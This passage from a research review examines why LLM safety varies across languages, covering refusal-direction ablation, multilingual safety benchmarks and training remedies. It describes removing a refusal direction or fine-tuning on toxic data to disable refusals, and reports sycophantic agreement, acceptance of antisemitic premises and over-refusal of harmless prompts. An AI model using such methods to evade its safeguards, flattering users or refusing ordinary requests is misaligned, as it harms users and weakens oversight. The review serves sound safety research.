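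The reward model used in PPO correctly told good answers from harmful ones 63% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in the low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. These poor ratings may be why PPO gave worse results than fine-tuning alone.

Fine-tuning in one high-resource language made the model safer only in high-resource languages, while fine-tuning in one low-resource language did not make it safer in either group.

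The experiment used a fairly small translation model to produce the training data and test requests, and to translate the answers back into English for GPT-4 to judge. Bad translations into Kamba or Igbo could have made the training less effective, regardless of what the model had learned in pretraining. The evidence for the pretraining explanation is also thin. Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The rate of harmful answers was 2.4 percentage points lower in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them didn't shrink.

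### Are toxic words easier to suppress than harmful requests are to recognise?

Avoiding toxic words and refusing harmful requests are different problems for a model. To avoid an insult, a model only has to make certain words less likely, and training can easily target the neurons that promote those words in many languages. To refuse a request for help with a scam, the model first has to recognise what the user wants. The request may contain no offensive words, and the model may be too weak in the language to detect the harm.

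Studies of how models refuse partly support this explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, worked with 14 languages and with the kind of internal signal that another developer had removed from the altered Llama model in Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests. They calculated a "refusal direction" from a model's internal vectors:

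r = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

To stop a model from refusing, they removed the part of each internal vector that lies along this direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. To make a model refuse, they added r instead.

Removing the refusal direction calculated from English requests led models to comply with far more harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all cases. The directions were also almost parallel across languages. These models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in German as in Thai.

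Even if the signal is shared, models still refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal is too weak in languages other than English because the models represent harmful and harmless requests too similarly. Harmful requests that the models answered had internal vectors between those of harmless requests and those of refused requests. When the researchers shifted these vectors towards the refused group, the models refused nearly all of the requests, so they had the ability to refuse but the requests hadn't triggered it.

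Their measure of separation, the silhouette score, only partly supports this. It compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, and is higher when the groups are further apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and only 0.22 in German, yet the model complied with just 3.5% of harmful requests in German. The score was higher in Yoruba, at 0.32, but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests. Poor separation therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the score is a bad measure of it.

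Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba was low-resource by most definitions. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B. The columns on adding and removing refer to the English refusal direction.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the direction | After removing it |
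|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 5% | – | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 25% | 1% | 99.8% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% | 99.1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% | 97.7% |

Here the separation score broadly matches how often the model refuses. Adding the English direction also more than halved compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, so the model can refuse in these languages even though it rarely does. This fits the idea that the model's main weakness is in recognizing harmful requests. Adding the direction to every request isn't a practical fix, because it would probably make the model refuse harmless ones too.

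Ivanova also calculated directions from Tajik and Bashkir requests and concludes that they don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This is mostly right for Bashkir, since removing its direction left compliance in English almost unchanged, at 6%. But removing the Tajik direction had a large effect, raising compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The Bashkir direction was also most similar to the English one in layers later than the one used for the test, so a different layer might have given a stronger result. The study covers only one model, and no native speaker checked the machine-translated requests.

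Studies of individual neurons also find that languages share some of the neurons involved in safety. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that affect refusals in both high-resource and other languages. Suppressing them made models less safe across the other languages, and strengthening them made refusals more consistent. *Safety Kernel* (2026) reports a similar set, defined as the neurons linked to safety in every language tested. That definition made some overlap likely, so the effects of changing the neurons are better evidence than the overlap itself. In models that process both images and text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) finds only moderate overlap between languages, with stronger transfer between similar ones.

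How much languages share also depends on the model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) split the internal vectors of three models into thousands of simpler features and looked for those linked to harmful answers and those linked to particular languages. The two kinds pointed in similar directions in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the safety signals were strongest, but stayed largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Where the directions were similar, changing the safety features could also change the language of the answer. This may be why English DPO made Llama 3.1 drift out of the prompt's language in the tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, although those tests measured toxicity rather than refusals.

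Safety can also be lost across languages. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poppi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language made models unsafe in others. Like removing the English refusal direction, this doesn't require the model to understand the other languages, because it disables a mechanism the model uses in all of them. Building safety is harder because the model must also recognise when safe behaviour is needed.

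The explanation has a serious rival, however. The experiments on toxicity and on refusals differ in their languages as well as in their tasks:

| | Languages with plenty of text | Languages with very little text |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | Large gains from English training | Not tested |
| More refusals | Moderate gains from training in a high-resource language | Little or no gain |

Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective API scores, none of which is as poorly resourced as Hausa or Kamba. For languages with plenty of text, both kinds of training carry over to some extent. The apparent difference between the tasks may therefore come mostly from comparing well-resourced languages such as Spanish with poorly resourced ones such as Hausa. The toxicity gains were larger even in well-resourced languages, but this could be because Li and colleagues used DPO, while Shen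 and colleagues used fine-tuning and PPO.

Reducing toxicity also depends on how well a model represents a language, since Hindi and Korean gained less from English training than Spanish did. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which detects swear words better than veiled insults. If English training mainly removes swearing, the results reveal little about abuse that a model can recognise only from context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell.

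The explanation is plausible but still untested. A fair test would use DPO to train two copies of one base model, one on English pairs about toxic text and the other on English pairs about harmful requests. Researchers would then measure both behaviours in the same languages, including Spanish and Tajik. Native speakers would have to rate the Tajik continuations, because Perspective API can't score them. They would also need to record whether the model understood each prompt, so that confused answers don't count as safe.

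## Do chat models refuse harmful requests equally well in every language?

Chat models refuse harmful requests better in some languages than in others, but English isn't always the safest. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in ten languages, most of them at several settings. Of the 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language tested.

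Toxicity scores can't show whether chat models refuse harmful requests equally well in every language, because a polite answer can still help someone do harm. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective API and Llama Guard scores, so each score accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. They concluded that Perspective API is better at detecting open abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard can also detect subtler dangers and harms other than rudeness. They compared the two tools only in English, the one language Llama Guard then supported, so the result doesn't show how closely the tools would agree in Hindi or Korean.

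Refusal tests give a model harmful requests and count the unsafe answers. Some also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### From XSafety to LinguaSafe

XSafety, first released in 2023, was an early test of this kind, with about 28,000 machine-translated prompts in ten languages and 14 categories. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) reports that when XSafety's developers tested four widely used models, all four gave significantly more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. M-ALERT (2024) is larger, with 75,000 prompts, but it covers only five well-resourced European languages, so it can't show how models behave in languages with little training text.

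*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, built from translated, culturally adapted and locally collected prompts. The researchers gave each prompt one of four severity levels, the lowest for harmless prompts that a model might mistake for dangerous ones. In one task, a model gets five prompts and marks the unsafe ones. In another, it answers a prompt, and the researchers use classifiers to check whether it refused and whether the answer was unsafe.

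The "vulnerability score" averages the unsafe-response rate with an error measure from the multiple-choice task. Lower scores are better, but a score of 20 doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were unsafe.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
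| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Four of the nine models scored best in English, and two more scored second-best in it. But Qwen2.5 7B scored better in nine of the other eleven languages than in English. Resource level doesn't explain the differences among the other languages well. Ning and colleagues class Chinese as high-resource and Bengali and Malay as low-resource, yet GPT-4o scored worse in Chinese than in either of the others.

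Claude 3.5 Sonnet had low scores in Arabic and Thai, but Ning and colleagues also found that it was often oversensitive to harmless prompts in these languages, perhaps because its developer had trained it on too few borderline examples in them. Its scores also call for some caution because they average 15.5 across languages but 12.0 across types of harm, while the two averages match for the other eight models.

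The prompts may account for some of the differences between languages. Many of the locally collected prompts have no counterpart in the other languages, so a model's Hungarian score may be high because the Hungarian prompts were harder.

### One prompt in twelve Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used the same prompts in every language. Researchers who knew the region wrote 500 prompts in English about topics such as caste, religion, health rumours and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Ten models responded to every prompt in all 12 languages, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

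Overall, 50.5% of the answers were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The unsafe rate ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen1.5 7B. All the answers are in South Asian languages, so they can be used to measure how consistent the models are across those languages, but not how much less safe they are than in English.

All twelve translations of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict, because a single different label counts as a failure. If a model gave each translation the usual label 84% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would match for only about 12% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report a more lenient consistency score for each model, ranging from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3, but they don't define it clearly enough to relate it to the 12.8%.

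The labels probably make the models look less consistent than they are. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a safe answer could contain "an appropriate refusal", but "refusal" was also a separate label. In the published examples, a reply that discourages arson is labelled safe, while one that declines to teach shoplifting is labelled a refusal. A model that behaved well in both Hindi and Odia could therefore get a different label in each.

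GPT-4o was also instructed to label factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so a small model that knows little Odia could have many answers labelled unsafe for factual errors rather than for helping someone do harm. The 200-token limit on answers may have added to the problem, since many models use more tokens for the same sentence in an Indian script than in English. One published Kannada answer is labelled ambiguous because it breaks off. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked that two multilingual tokenizers could represent all 12 languages, but this doesn't show how many answers the limit cut short.

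Refusals of harmless prompts are easier to interpret. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi (61.6%) and 30% of them in Bengali. Qwen1.5 7B refused 34% in Hindi, the best-resourced of the 12 languages. Both are small, older models and may have refused some questions because they didn't understand them. But Llama 4, among the most consistent models in the study, also refused 23% of the harmless prompts in Telugu. Telugu speakers with ordinary questions can get worse service even from a model that rarely gives unsafe answers.

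### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

An unsafe-response rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in general, the language may be difficult for it, or one prompt may be unusually hard to recognise as harmful in that language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same answers.

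They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm. Each model ran at up to four settings that controlled how random its answers were, and at each setting it answered every prompt ten times. This gave 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

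As in the DPO loss, σ turns any number into a probability. The other symbols have these meanings:

- **θ** is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- **δ** is how much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language than in English.
- **β** is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- **γ** is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts.
- **τ** is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
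- **α** is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. If α is 1, θ is 0.92 and β is −2, the sum in the brackets is 0.92 + 2 = 2.92, and σ(2.92) is 0.95, so the model answers unsafely about 5% of the time. If γ is 0.3, τ is 1 and δ is zero in another language, the sum falls to 1.62 and the probability of a safe answer falls to 0.83, so the unsafe rate is about 17%. If δ were 1.3 instead, meaning that this model was unusually safe in that language, the probability would be 0.95 again.

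A γ of 1.3 and a τ of zero would also give 0.83, so we can't tell from the answers to one prompt whether the result comes from the prompt or the language. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. The method also pushes the other values of τ towards zero unless there is strong evidence against it.

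The choice of these 40 prompts is a weak point. In simulations that resembled the real data, with half of all prompts behaving differently across languages, 27% of the chosen prompts should have been excluded. The estimates are still useful for prediction. When the researchers hid a fifth of the data, the full formula ranked a randomly chosen safe result above an unsafe one 94% of the time. Without τ the figure was 89%, so some gaps seem to be specific to particular prompts in particular languages. But when the researchers hid a whole model family, averaging the other models' results for the same prompt and language predicted better than the formula.

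After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the remaining 275 prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models also gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in the low-resource languages, so a test that collects only one answer per prompt will be noisiest in those languages.

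Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gaps between languages are largest for requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons, and smaller for abstract harms such as discrimination. Their evidence for theft depends heavily on one prompt about stealing a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ. Theft has the highest average among the 100 largest values, at 4.0, but without those seven entries its average would be about 2.1, below that for weapons.

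### Models that were least safe in English

The unsafe-response rate over all ten languages ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and the differences between model families were large:

| Family | Models | Combinations of model and setting | Unsafe-response rate | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
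| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 combinations. If all ten were equally safe, chance would make English the least safe for about six. Different settings of the same model aren't independent, but the result was similar when only one setting per model was counted. English was then the least safe for six of the 16.

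Grok is the main reason unsafe responses were more common in English. Its unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest when Grok models answered without reasoning, at 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. The DeepSeek model also did worst in English, but this matters less to users because its overall rate was only about 3%. GPT and Claude models were on average less safe in other languages than in English, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

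Grok makes up about a quarter of the 61 combinations and has by far the highest rates, so it also affects the totals. English was the least safe language when the researchers pooled all the combinations, but that result is weak evidence about any other developer's models.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 3,080 prompts from XSafety, which shares only four of its ten languages with MultiJail. English was again the least safe language for 22 of the 53 combinations with results. They take this as evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one benchmark or to Grok. But eight of Grok's 16 combinations no longer did worst in English, while eight of the 12 GPT combinations now did. Each model answered the XSafety prompts only once, so chance may explain some of the change. Still, whether a developer's models are least safe in English seems to depend partly on the prompts.

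### Confusion and bad translations

Grok gave unsafe responses more often in English than in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, and failure to understand the requests seems to explain little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to identify answers that showed this kind of confusion. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's answers across the three languages, and 4% of those in Javanese. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point in each language, and the English rate was still at least six points higher than the other three.

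That check finds only obvious confusion, such as a request for a translation or an answer on an unrelated subject. It would miss a model that understood the request but knew too little Javanese to give useful instructions. The rating scale counted vague information without practical detail as safe, so poor language skills could lower the unsafe-response rate. The researchers therefore also read 300 prompts and answers from models that did worst in English. They describe detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. Weak answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although 300 examples can't show how much of it weak answers do explain.

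Translation errors are a separate problem. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail and found 40 translations that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable faults. One Bengali translation replaced illegal drugs with medicine, and another changed a question about attacking a country with nuclear weapons into one about letting it build them. Such errors change what the test measures, because a model may answer a request that no longer sounds harmful.

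The average τ was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well translated ones. But bad translations were rare, so translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Bad translations matter most for the extreme cases, which researchers are most likely to pick out as examples of unsafe behaviour.

A correct translation can still change how threatening a request sounds. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but large gaps between languages, and they saw a cultural explanation for 12. Some of those 12 prompts mentioned American institutions or identity numbers that mean little elsewhere. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible cause.

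None of these checks explains why Grok did worst in English. The prompts were originally written in English and may sound more natural there, but that would affect every developer's models, and most didn't show the pattern on MultiJail. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and caution differently in English. The study can't test this because it used only closed models and had no access to their training data or internal signals.

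### Answers that accept a hateful premise

A model can fail without giving dangerous instructions. If a user's question assumes that a conspiracy theory is true, a calm answer that leaves the assumption unchallenged may reinforce it. Ordinary refusal tests are likely to miss this because the user hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared four chat models' answers in English and Persian in March 2026, soon after a war began between the United States and Iran. It asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the war and antisemitism. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, all four were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

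One question described American behaviour towards Iran as "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok replied in English that no credible evidence supported this and that the idea echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

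Some of the differences were in knowledge rather than attitudes. Several Persian answers treated the war as a possible future event, and ADL doesn't know why the Persian answers were so often out of date. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. This suggests that ChatGPT searched the web less often in Persian, which would explain both the outdated answers and the missing links without any difference in safety training.

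ADL's examples show that the problem exists, but ADL reports no rates, so we can't tell how large the gap is or how often Persian speakers would encounter it. Its staff translated the Persian answers with Gemini and compared them by close reading, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. ADL reports 800 answers, but eight questions asked ten times in two languages to four models would give 640. The wording also wasn't fully comparable, because the Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, while the English word is rare and stands out. ADL acknowledges this but argues that a model should still point out what the word implies.

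In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a similar tendency in 38 languages. They gave six open models a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They then computed which reply each model assigned a higher probability, adjusting for length. All six models favored the agreeing reply more often in languages that developers rarely include in instruction tuning, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model tuned for Indian languages.

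The models were no more cautious on dangerous subjects. In Qwen2.5 7B, agreement rose by 18 points on neutral subjects and by 20 on subjects such as illegal activities. Because the models chose between two replies instead of writing their own, badly written answers couldn't affect the results, but the models may not have understood the text. A model that understood neither reply might choose each about half the time, which would look like a rise in agreement if it rarely agreed in English. Guessing can't fully explain the results, though, because some models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous subjects.

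Training in a language seems to improve refusals only in that language. Sarvam-M agreed to harmful requests slightly less often in the group that contains Hindi, Tamil and Urdu than in the high-resource group, and Gemma 3 12B agreed at almost the same rate in both. But both models agreed much more often in languages left out of their tuning.

### Is the gap shrinking?

The four models in the earliest results were all safest in English, while the 22 combinations in the latest were least safe in it. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, so these results don't show that the gap has shrunk or reversed over time.

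In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, newer models weren't always safer. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the safest Gemini model tested, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash was the least safe. Claude 3 Haiku was the safest Claude model tested, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least safe. But GPT-4.1 mini was safer than the older GPT-4o mini. These results are averages over ten languages, so they show changes in overall safety, not in the gap between languages. Most of the models were small, fast versions, and developers have since released stronger ones.

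Results for one version of a model may not predict results for the next. Grok-3 had the lowest unsafe rate in IndicSafe, at 1%, while versions of Grok 4 had the highest in the tests on MultiJail. Differences in prompts and judges may explain much of that contrast, but it still makes calling any developer's models generally safe or unsafe across languages difficult.

The Grok models with and without reasoning offer a cleaner comparison, because they answered the same prompts and had the same judge. The difference between English and Bengali was 16.6 percentage points without reasoning and 3.2 points with it. English, the less safe language, also improved more in proportion. Its rate of unsafe responses fell by 72%, compared with 64% for Bengali. The gap shrank here as overall safety improved, but that doesn't always happen. In Lingua-SafetyBench, the gap was widest for the largest Qwen3-VL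 model.

For the safest models, the tests are now too small to show whether the gap between languages is shrinking. With 315 prompts per language, an unsafe-response rate of 3% equals about nine prompts that always get an unsafe response, and a gap of one percentage point equals about three. Asking each prompt ten times makes the rate for those prompts more precise but doesn't add new ones. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including one about preventing credit card fraud. A few unclear or badly translated prompts could therefore create or hide a one-point gap.

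## What narrows the gap between languages, and at what cost?

Several remedies make models much safer outside English, but none has closed the gap. One of the largest improvements came from MPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English. It cut the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rates in Bengali and English from 35 percentage points to 10. The usual drawback is that models and filters also reject harmless speech, and few studies measure how often. One team in Singapore did, and found that one version of its model refused 69% of harmless prompts.

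### Filtering the pretraining text

Filters for pretraining text can remove harmless speech along with abuse. A word list can't distinguish a page that attacks gay people as "queers" from a history of the queer rights movement. A classifier uses more context, but it learns from labelled examples. If the labellers mistook a dialect for rudeness, the classifier will repeat their mistake.

Such mistakes are well documented in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The labels were part of the problem, because raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, raters with more racist beliefs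 were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on those raters' labels would remove more speech by Black Americans and less of the abuse aimed at them.

Sabadin and colleagues also tested a word list, HurtLex, on sentences in eleven languages that native-speaking experts had written or checked. These included hateful sentences without slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it. In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones, which is worse than random guessing. In Arabic, it flagged only 4% of the harmless sentences but missed every hateful one.

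A longer word list doesn't solve this. The researchers had removed very common words, such as "people", from HurtLex. With those words left in, it missed 46% of the hateful English sentences, fewer than before, but flagged 70% of the harmless ones. Depending on the language, an open toxicity classifier flagged 39% to 62% of the harmless sentences and missed 19% to 54% of the hateful ones.

These sentences were chosen to be difficult, and a filter would remove a far smaller share of ordinary web pages. The test also concerned moderation rather than pretraining. But a pretraining filter built from the same tools would have the same biases and apply them to billions of pages. It might also remove many replies to abuse, which could teach a model how to respond to it.

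Dan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the damage. Developers can give suspect pages less weight instead of deleting them, or use filters designed to spare dialect. It is unclear whether filtering narrows the gap between languages. Filtering could even widen the gap, since a list that covers English well and Arabic badly leaves more of the Arabic abuse in place. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain two models on the same multilingual text, one with the filter and one without.

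### Preference data from native speakers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers labelled each prompt global if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or local if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. A Spanish question about how many laundry capsules it would take to kill oneself is global. A Filipino question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated is local, because the reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the school system has excluded. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

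There were too few prompts to train on, so the researchers took 100 per language, half global and half local, and had a language model rephrase them to create more. Two models then answered each new prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 general ones so that safety examples made up about 15% of the data.

They used this mixture to train an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in six of the languages. On English prompts translated into the other five languages, fine-tuning on the preferred answers reduced harmful responses by 57%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced them by 55%. On prompts written by native speakers, the DPO version improved most in Arabic (79%) and Hindi (72%) and least in French (32%), where harmful responses to local prompts increased.

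The researchers then varied the kind of safety example given to the model. The table shows the percentage of responses to the native-written prompts that were harmful. The original model's rates, calculated from the published reductions, were about 26% for local harms and 36% for global ones.

| Safety examples used | Local harms, fine-tuning | Local harms, with DPO | Global harms, fine-tuning | Global harms, with DPO |
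|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either local or global harms clearly helped with the other. With DPO, local examples worked best even against global harms, a surprising result that the researchers can't firmly explain. This advantage was small or absent with fine-tuning alone, so it is too early to conclude that developers should collect only local examples.

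GPT-4 labelled these responses, and it was more lenient than people. When native speakers checked a sample, they judged 57% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with GPT-4's 31%. After fine-tuning and DPO, the native speakers' figure fell to 31% and GPT-4's to 14%. The relative improvement was similar (46% according to native speakers, 53% according to GPT-4), but the trained model still gave about twice as many harmful responses as GPT-4's labels suggest.

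General ability mostly improved after DPO training. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's on 71% of ordinary requests, although the DPO model became worse at translation. Neither test was designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

The Hindi results also don't show how safe the model is when people write Hindi in Latin letters. The native speakers wrote their prompts that way, but the researchers converted them to the Hindi script before using them.

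### Learning to refuse too much in Singlish

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of SEA-LION on 25,000 Singlish prompts, half harmless and half unsafe, made from posts on a Singaporean forum and Reddit. For each unsafe prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good answer, and the SEA-LION model's original response served as the bad one. Harmless prompts had only a good answer.

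DPO could therefore use only the unsafe prompts, while KTO, which doesn't need pairs, could use both kinds. The table shows the results on 25,000 other prompts.

| Version of SEA-LION | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
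| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

DPO's training data contained only prompts that the model should refuse, so the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. When the researchers removed the harmless prompts from KTO's training data, its over-refusal rate also rose, from 1.0% to 30.6%. The lack of harmless examples therefore seems to explain most of DPO's over-refusal. A fairer test of DPO would add pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a refusal.

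The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* repeats the figure, but the measured rate of toxic responses fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate instead. If the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts and 8.7% of its responses were toxic, at least 8.3% of the responses counted as both refusals and toxic. The model may have repeated insults while refusing, or the toxicity classifier may have flagged harmless refusals. The real reduction could therefore be larger than 83%, but checking this would require reading the flagged refusals.

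The other drawbacks were small. Average scores on a set of general English tests fell by about 3% with fine-tuning followed by KTO. The reduction in toxicity also seemed to carry over to standard English, since toxic responses on ToxiGen fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

### Is translated data good enough?

Most developers rely on translated English data, but ordinary translation programs can damage code, formulas and web addresses. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) instead had Llama 3.1 405B translate only the ordinary language into Hindi and leave the rest unchanged. Another model graded each translation for qualities such as fluency and accuracy, and they kept only those with full marks, which removed about half of the data.

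They used the translations to train a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model. Adding 20,000 Hindi examples to 200,000 English ones raised its score on Hindi maths problems from 30% to 39%. With the same amount of data from Google's translation service, the score was 36%. But with 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, the model trained on Google's translations scored higher on three of the four tests, so the advantage of selective translation isn't as consistent as the researchers conclude. Filtering halved the amount of data but made little overall difference to the final models.

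These results aren't evidence about safety, which the researchers didn't test. Their method also skips the safety examples, about 5% of the data, because Llama would often refuse to translate harmful text. The researchers instead used a classifier to pick out these examples and translated them all with Google's service, so the best translation method wasn't available for the examples where mistranslating a threat or insult would matter most.

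Direct comparisons of native and translated safety data are rare. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites two from work on guard models. Adding simple translations to the training data made LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, less accurate. CultureGuard, trained on data adapted to local cultures, did better on tests in other languages than models trained on translated English data. For chat models, a fair comparison would require training one copy of a model on native preference data and another on an equal amount of translated data, then testing both on local and global harms.

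The improvement from global examples alone suggests that translation can teach a model to refuse common harms, even though it adds no local content.

### Matching the strength of English preferences

English-only DPO lowers toxicity in many languages, but refusals carry over less well. *MPO* uses the model's behaviour in English as a target for its behaviour elsewhere. It needs pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and starts by measuring how strongly the model prefers the safe one:

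RG = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x)

Here, x is the harmful request, y_w the safe answer and y_l the unsafe one. Dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. The result is called the reward gap.

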